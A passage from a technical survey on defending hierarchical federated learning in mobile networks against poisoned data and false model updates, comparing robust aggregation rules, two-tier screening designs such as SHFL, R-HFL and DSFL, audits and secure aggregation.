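Spread poisoning could in principle cause different errors at different stations. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one sender's complete model, as Krum does, is resilient when the false entries can be in different positions in different models. Every model may then contain some false entries, and Krum returns those in the model it picks. The median can still work if most stations send a correct value for each individual parameter. In the one-parameter example, however, reversed channel data shift the parameter in the same direction at every station, so the median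 cannot rely on a correct majority.

An operator therefore has to either deal with a spread attack before the stations train, for example with the loss-based data filter, or check the merged model against trusted measurements.

### What robust merging costs

A robust rule can lose a lot of accuracy by discarding honest updates when nobody attacks. On Malkani's skin-image data, with no attack and every centre weighted equally, plain averaging reached a balanced accuracy of 49.6%, the median 44.3% and Krum 23.2%. Centered clipping reached 49.4%, so a rule can be robust without losing much accuracy.

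The harm falls mainly on whichever participant has unusual data. On the skin images, this was the largest centre, whose influence under the median was about half of an equal share. In the heart-disease records, it was the smallest hospital, with 30 patients in the training data. In a mobile network, it might be the only station in a tunnel or a mountain valley. The merged model would then work worst for the phones around that station, and the average error across the network might barely show it.

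Average accuracy can hide an attack in the same way. In one of Malkani's tests on the heart data, a malicious hospital sent updates within the normal spread of honest ones. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 percentage points of accuracy when updates were combined by median, but almost nothing under plain averaging with equal weights. The operator should therefore check the model's error in each cell.

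Even a perfect combining rule cannot replace the data that an attacked participant would have supplied. Malkani repeated the training without the attacker to separate the effect of losing honest data from the effect of the attack. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, accuracy under the unweighted median fell by about 11 points, 7.5 from the missing data and 3.8 from the attack. If attackers surround a station whose area differs from the others, a median can keep their influence out of the global model, but the model still learns little about that area.

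Fang and colleagues expect stations to have fairly similar data, which would keep these drawbacks small. They acknowledge that if the data differ greatly, StoMedian may filter out most of the stations' parameters and learn as slowly as FedMedian. In extreme cases, the plain average can defend better against false labels, as in the theorem by Peng and colleagues.

False models are harder to defend against when there are few stations. With four stations, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is the same as the median, Krum has no guarantee against even one false model, and two colluding stations are half of the network. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulated four airlines that train a model to predict engine failures. When two of them colluded, the median and the trimmed mean failed as completely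 as plain averaging.

Krum resisted that attack, but an operator shouldn't rely on this. With four models and one assumed attacker, Krum's original definition scores each model only by its distance to its nearest neighbour. If two attackers send identical models, that distance is zero, and Krum selects one of them unless the two honest models are also identical.

### Choosing the assumed number of attackers

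The trimmed mean and Krum both require the operator to set how many false models to expect, and the operator usually doesn't know the true number. In the example with seven stations, dropping one value at each end instead of two leaves one of the attackers' 5s in the average, and the result rises from 1.27 to 1.94.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove that the two possible mistakes are very different. If the assumed number $\hat f$ is below the true number $f$, a rule can fail completely, and training may never settle. If it is equal or higher, the best achievable error is of the order of

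$$\frac{\hat f}{N-f-\hat f}\; G^2$$

where $G^2$ measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ. For ten honest stations, the fraction is 0.11 if the operator assumes one attacker and 0.67 if the operator assumes four. Excessive caution therefore makes the unavoidable error about six times as large, but this hardly matters if the stations' data are nearly alike.

The experiments tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. In half of the runs, four clients sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy when the clients' data were very different and when they were fairly similar.

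| Values dropped at each end | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Dropping seven of 16 values at each end leaves the two middle ones, so the last row is the median. The median can be used without estimating the number of attackers because it always guards against the largest number that any rule can withstand.

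Random noise is a crude attack, and a more careful one would probably do more damage in the last two rows. Even so, underestimating the number of attackers did more harm than overestimating it. Expecting three attackers when there were four left the model with 25.7% accuracy on similar data and almost useless on different data. Expecting seven when there were none lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on similar data and 22.2 on different data.

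For stations with similar data, a high estimate or the median is therefore safer. Where cells differ strongly, according to Chen and colleagues (2025), a low estimate may let an attack through, but a high one makes the model considerably worse even if nobody attacks.

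## Defences that work at both tiers, and what hidden updates prevent

A macro station that only compares merged models cannot detect an error they all share, and a base station that screens its own devices has no information about other cells. Several designs therefore screen at both tiers. Most rely on the base stations to screen honestly, and many need access to each device's update, which some privacy techniques and radio schemes prevent.

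### SHFL: ranking devices and weighting stations

*SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024) screens devices at edge servers, which correspond to base stations, and then screens the edge servers' models in the cloud.

An edge server ranks its devices by how far their models are from the current global model. It drops as many of the farthest devices as the operator expects to be hostile, then picks participants at random from the rest. For example, with ten devices, three expected attackers and room for three participants, it drops the three farthest devices and picks three of the other seven. The random draw gives honest devices with somewhat unusual data a chance to take part.

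The selected devices start training only after the draw, so a hostile device could send a harmless model for the ranking and a false one for the merge unless the edge server checks again.

The edge server merges the models by FedAvg. The cloud then gives edge server $i$ a score that rises with its amount of data $D_i$ and falls with the distance $b_i$ between its model and the global one:

$$x_i = \frac{D_i}{\min_j D_j}\cdot\frac{\max_j b_j}{b_i}$$

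To turn scores into weights, the cloud maximizes the sum of $x_i\log(w_i+1)$. Each weight $w_i$ must be at least $\zeta$, and all weights together may not exceed $\tau$. This is a convex optimization problem with a single best solution. For $n$ edge servers, if none is at the minimum, the solution is

$$w_i = (\tau+n)\,\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j} - 1$$

Against strong attacks, Tavallaie and colleagues set $\tau$ to 10 and $\zeta$ to 0.1 for ten edge servers, so the lowest possible share of the weight is 1%. Suppose all ten servers have equal data, nine have models at distance 1 from the global model, and the tenth has a model at distance 2. The tenth server gets only 1% of the weight, even if it is honest and serves an unusual area. It could get its normal weight back by claiming twice as much data.

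The formula also gives a model more weight if it barely changes. If the tenth model is at distance 0.1, it gets 91% of the weight and the other nine get 1% each. Its small change contributes 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091, while the nine honest changes together contribute 0.09. A hostile station that sends a small step in the wrong direction can therefore cancel the honest changes and stop training.

A log from the simulation shows a similar weakness. Attackers took part under two of the ten edge servers, and in the first round these two had weights of about 1.7, compared with about 0.8 for the others. Their weights were still the highest in the second round and dropped to 0.1 only in the third. The backdoor attack CHAMP keeps its updates close to the global model, so it might also benefit from SHFL's preference for small changes, but Tavallaie and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

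### How SHFL performed

The simulation had 100 devices under ten edge servers, and 30 devices took part in each round. Five or ten attackers used projected gradient ascent, which trains a model to make more errors and then scales it to an ordinary length. In other runs, 30 or 40 attackers gave their samples random labels. The baselines were FedAvg, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

The table gives the highest accuracy reached in 100 rounds with ten gradient-ascent attackers. In the columns for different data, each device had images of only one class.

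| Rule | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 97% | 88% | 52% | 50% |
| FedAvg | 96% | 10% | 25% | 11% |
| Multi-Krum | 96% | 15% | 29% | 31% |
| Trimmed mean | 95% | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| SHFL | 97% | 78% | 56% | 49% |

Tavallaie and colleagues report that SHFL reduces the attacks' effect on accuracy by up to 31%, although several gaps in the table are larger. A method's highest accuracy also does not reflect later collapses. In one MNIST run with a convolutional network, Multi-Krum's accuracy dropped from 97.6% to 14.1% in round 26.

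SHFL's results against false labels were less convincing. On CIFAR-10 with similar data, it reached 41% accuracy with 30 attackers and 46% with 40, while plain FedAvg reached 49% and 48%. The filter may have removed useful honest updates while the false labels did little harm. On Fashion-MNIST with similar data, SHFL's reported accuracy of 97% under attack may be an error, because it matches the MNIST result and is 9 percentage points higher than FedAvg's accuracy without an attack.

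The comparison also favours SHFL because the baselines ran with all 100 devices under one server. The results therefore do not separate the effects of SHFL's checks and the hierarchy. All attackers were devices, so the results do not cover hostile edge servers. Because edge servers run the first check and report the data counts, a hostile one could skip the check and overstate its count.

### Four other designs

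In *Robust Hierarchical Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection in Cloud-Edge-End Cooperation Networks*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe R-HFL, a defence that runs entirely at the edge. An edge server computes the cosine similarity between each device's model and the server's own previous model, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server drops models that score below a threshold and averages the rest. The cloud then averages the edge models without checking them.

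The test used MNIST with five edge servers and 25 devices, each with two classes of digits. In any round, each device had a 50% chance of attacking. With a threshold of 0.5, R-HFL raised accuracy from 41% to 86% when attackers added noise to their models, and from 1% to 86% when they flipped signs. Without an attack, accuracy was 89%.

When training data were noisy, the same threshold identified only about half of the models correctly. The noisy data did little damage, however, since accuracy was 84.7% even without the filter. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased accuracy to 86.6%. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an update, so a hostile device could pass the check with a very large update that points in roughly the right direction.

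Zhou and colleagues show how the filter changes what the model learns. If it drops device $i$ with probability $p_i$, training approaches a minimum, or another point where the gradient is zero, of

$$\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)\,f_i(x)$$

where $f_i$ is the loss on that device's data and $N$ is the number of devices. An honest device that the filter drops half of the time therefore counts only half as much.

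*Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (HaghighiFard and Coleri, 2025) describes a scheme that checks updates at both tiers. One vehicle in each cluster, the cluster head, merges the cluster's updates and sends the result to the mobile core network. The head checks each update's length and direction and keeps a reliability score for each vehicle, based on past accuracy, participation and suspicious updates. The core network applies similar checks to the heads and compares the clusters with each other. The heads and the core network both need validation data to measure accuracy.

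In simulations with 25 or 50 vehicles, a fifth of them added noise, trained in the wrong direction, or did both. With the full scheme, accuracy on MNIST stayed within 2 to 3 percentage points of the 95% reached without an attack. Without the comparison between clusters, accuracy fell by up to 7 points. The full scheme also converged in up to 17% fewer rounds than simpler defences.

Two of the thresholds look unsuitable for small networks. The length check flags values at least three standard deviations from the mean, but among ten or fewer values, a single outlier can hardly ever be that far from the mean. The comparison between clusters blocks any cluster whose average cosine similarity to the others is below 0.9. Suppose nine honest clusters propose the same change and a tenth proposes the opposite. Each honest cluster has a similarity of 1 to eight others and −1 to the hostile one, an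 average of 0.78, so the core network would block all ten. The good results suggest this did not happen in the simulation, but using the median similarity would be safer than using the average.

Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHIELD* that robust rules designed for a single server do not protect a hierarchy. They tested SHIELD on several datasets against attacks by hostile devices and found that it worked and barely changed accuracy when there was no attack. Siriwardhana describes what is probably the same approach in *Robust federated learning for resilient distributed networking*. The edge server sorts updates into clusters, removes outliers and merges each cluster, and the top server then selects the best cluster. The top server can therefore compare more than one model per station, but selecting a single cluster could exclude honest devices with unusual data.

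*Robust hierarchical federated learning with dual-layer filtering mechanism* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter aimed at both poisoned local data and poisoned models in transmission.

| Design | Poisoned data | False models from devices | False models from stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHFL | Tested with random labels | Tested with gradient ascent | No, it trusts edge servers |
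| R-HFL | Tested with noisy data | Tested with noise and flipped signs | No, the cloud averages without checks |
| Vehicular scheme | Not tested | Tested with noise and gradient ascent | Includes checks, but no separate test of hostile heads |
| SHIELD | Yes, according to Siriwardhana's thesis | Yes | No, the attackers are devices |
| Dual-layer filter | Yes | Yes, as poisoned models in transmission | Unclear |

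### Checking a station's merge

Alqattan and colleagues and the survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) point out that intermediate nodes give attackers more places to attack. The vehicular scheme can detect a merged model that looks unusual, but a slightly falsified one would probably pass, so the top server still needs a way to check the merged model against the device updates.

Several stations could merge the same devices' updates. If three stations do this, their results should match, and the top server can use the majority result if one station is dishonest. In the overlap scheme of Liu and colleagues (2026), some devices send their models to several stations, but each station also merges updates from other devices. Honest results therefore differ, so the scheme does not provide this check.

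The top server could instead audit stations at random by asking for the device updates and recalculating the average. Devices would have to sign their updates so that the station could not invent them. If a hostile station falsifies its average every round and the server audits one of ten stations per round, the server has a 90% chance of catching it within 22 rounds.

Audits use a lot of backhaul capacity. If each station serves 100 devices, one audit per round adds 100 device models to the ten merged models that the stations normally send. Auditing also requires the server to keep earlier global models to undo the damage, and it exposes the audited cell's individual updates to the server. SHFL, R-HFL and the vehicular scheme do not include such audits.

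Verifiable aggregation can check a station's calculation without revealing the updates. For example, devices can send the top server short fingerprints that add up as the updates do. In the earlier example of a false merge, four devices return values that average 1.0. If each also sends the server its value multiplied by a secret number, 7, the fingerprints average 7.0. If the station reports 1.1 instead of 1.0, the server multiplies that by 7, gets 7.7 and detects the mismatch. For a full model, each parameter has its own secret multiplier, and the device sends only the sum of the products.

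This simple version fails if a hostile device tells the station the secret numbers. A station could also block both a device's update and its fingerprint, then claim that the device lost its connection. Even a perfect check proves only that the station averaged the updates correctly, not that the devices sent honest ones.

*DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) lists several systems that could help. VerifyNet makes the result of secure aggregation verifiable. PVD-FL uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that updates and merges are correct without revealing their contents, though Herath and colleagues say such proofs require substantial computation. SEAR uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. A station could screen and merge updates there, but every station would need suitable hardware,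 and Herath and colleagues question how well this scales.

A more radical defence, ByzTierFL by Xu, Dong and colleagues, replaces the central merging server with a consensus procedure that uses model screening and reputations. However, its tiers group devices by delay and data quality, so they do not correspond to the layers of a mobile network.

None of these results measures how well a check catches a base station that falsifies its merge.

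### When the station receives only a sum

Operators may have good reason to hide individual updates, because an update can reveal information about the data used to compute it, and a server can sometimes reconstruct training samples from it. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of many updates to the server.

A common way to hide updates is to add random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose two phones have the values 3 and 5 and agree on the random number 40. One sends 3 + 40 = 43 and the other sends 5 − 40 = −35. Neither message reveals the phone's value, but their sum is still 8. With more phones, each pair agrees on its own mask, and the phones also share backup information so that the server can remove the masks of phones that disconnect.

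The hierarchy reduces the number of pairs of phones that have to agree on a mask. With 1,000 phones, there are 499,500 pairs if every phone has to agree with every other, but only 49,500 if the phones are split into ten cells of 100 and masks are needed only within each cell.

However, the station can no longer shorten an oversized update or apply a median, a trimmed mean or Krum to the devices' updates, because these methods need the individual values. The top tier can still take a median of the stations' sums, but six attackers at six different stations were enough to break this combination in the earlier network of 1,111 devices.

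Over-the-air merging has the same effect, because all devices transmit at once and the station receives only the sum of their signals. A device's transmission power limits how much it can add to the sum, but an attacker with a stronger transmitter could add more.

In the semi-federated design of Zheng and colleagues, the station decodes the uploaded samples before it adds up the gradients over the air, so it can screen the samples but not the gradients. Each device also sends the average of its gradient's entries and the average of their squares, which the station uses to put all gradients on a common scale. The station could also use the average of the squares to work out the gradient's length and spot an oversized one, but the device calculates this average itself and could report a false value.

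### Screening hidden updates

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PPBR*, try to combine privacy and screening at both tiers. They point out that encryption suitable for mobile devices allows encrypted values to be added with little computation, but most robust rules also need to sort or compare them. The noise that some methods add for privacy also makes hostile updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

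In PPBR, each device calculates the shares of selected model parameters that are positive, negative and zero. It adds noise to these three numbers and sends them to the edge server, which sorts the devices into two groups and keeps the larger one. Secure aggregation then merges the remaining updates. The cloud server uses encrypted calculations to compare the lengths of the merged updates, remove outliers and limit the rest to the median length.

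In simulations with 240 devices, PPBR was more accurate than six robust rules under all the attacks tested, including flipped labels and coordinated false models. In the default setting, 30% of devices were hostile and data were moderately heterogeneous. Each device needed less than half a second of computation per round. The encrypted data came to 36 MB for the MNIST model and 133 MB for the Fashion-MNIST model, which He and colleagues estimate take 0.6 and 2.1 seconds to send over 5G.

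The first check relies on a summary that the device itself produces. A hostile device could send an honest-looking summary and then a false update, which the edge server would not see.

He and colleagues also allow for hostile edge servers, but the attacks they list and test come from devices. An edge server could reverse a merged update without changing its length, so the update would pass the cloud's check. It could also make an oversized update look normal, because it has to decrypt a disguised version of the squared length and return the result to the cloud. If it returned a hundredth of that number, the update would appear to be a tenth of its real length.

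### Sums over small groups

Another compromise is to reveal sums over small groups of devices instead of one sum for the whole cell. The station can compare the groups, while each update stays hidden among several others. Larger groups give more privacy but leave the station with fewer sums to compare.

The table shows this trade-off for a station that has 100 devices and takes the median of the group averages, with no limit on the size of an update.

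| Devices per group | Groups | Fewest attackers that can break the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hiding) | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 (one sum) | 1 | 1 |

These numbers assume that each attacker is in a different group. If the station assigns devices to ten groups at random, five attackers end up in five different groups about a third of the time.

Changing the groups every round can help identify attackers. A device that always attacks makes its group bad every round, while an honest device is in a bad group only when it is placed with an attacker. With five attackers and groups of ten, that happens in about 39% of rounds. If the station could reliably recognise bad groups, it could clearly distinguish the attackers after ten rounds. But groups must not overlap within a round. If the server knows the sum of the updates from devices A and B and the sum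 from A, B and C, it can subtract the first from the second to get C's update.

*Securing Multi-Layer Federated Learning* (Gouge, 2025) applies a similar idea to a hierarchy. A neural network learns to recognise unusual merged updates from edge servers, and the system then scores each device by how often it appears in suspicious groups. This works only if the groups change, because phones that take part under the same station in every round have identical records.

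Herath and colleagues' DSFL combines group sums with two servers, one run by the service provider and one by a third party. It builds on an earlier system, LSFL, in which each device splits its update $w$ into $w+\epsilon$ and $w-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and sends one part to each server. Neither part reveals the update, but the noise cancels when the servers add their totals.

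LSFL has a serious flaw. To screen devices, the provider's server calculates half of each device's second part minus the average update, and sends the results to the third party. If one hostile device sends the third party its second part, the third party can work out the average and then every other device's update.

DSFL groups the devices to prevent this. It measures how far each group deviates from the others, then lowers the credit of suspicious devices and rewards reliable ones. In tests where up to 30% of devices were hostile and flipped labels or sent noise, it reached 97.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. FedAvg fell to 9.39% under a moderate attack.

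DSFL reportedly takes 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 kilobytes per round. That much data holds only about 270,000 32-bit numbers, and each device sends two parts, so a large model would probably take much more. DSFL also assumes that both servers follow the protocol, even if they try to learn private information, so it does not protect against a station that falsifies its merge. Its two servers also work side by side, not at different tiers.

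A base station could also use groups with over-the-air merging by giving each group its own time slot. With 100 devices in ten groups, the upload would take ten slots, compared with one slot without groups and 100 if every device transmitted separately.
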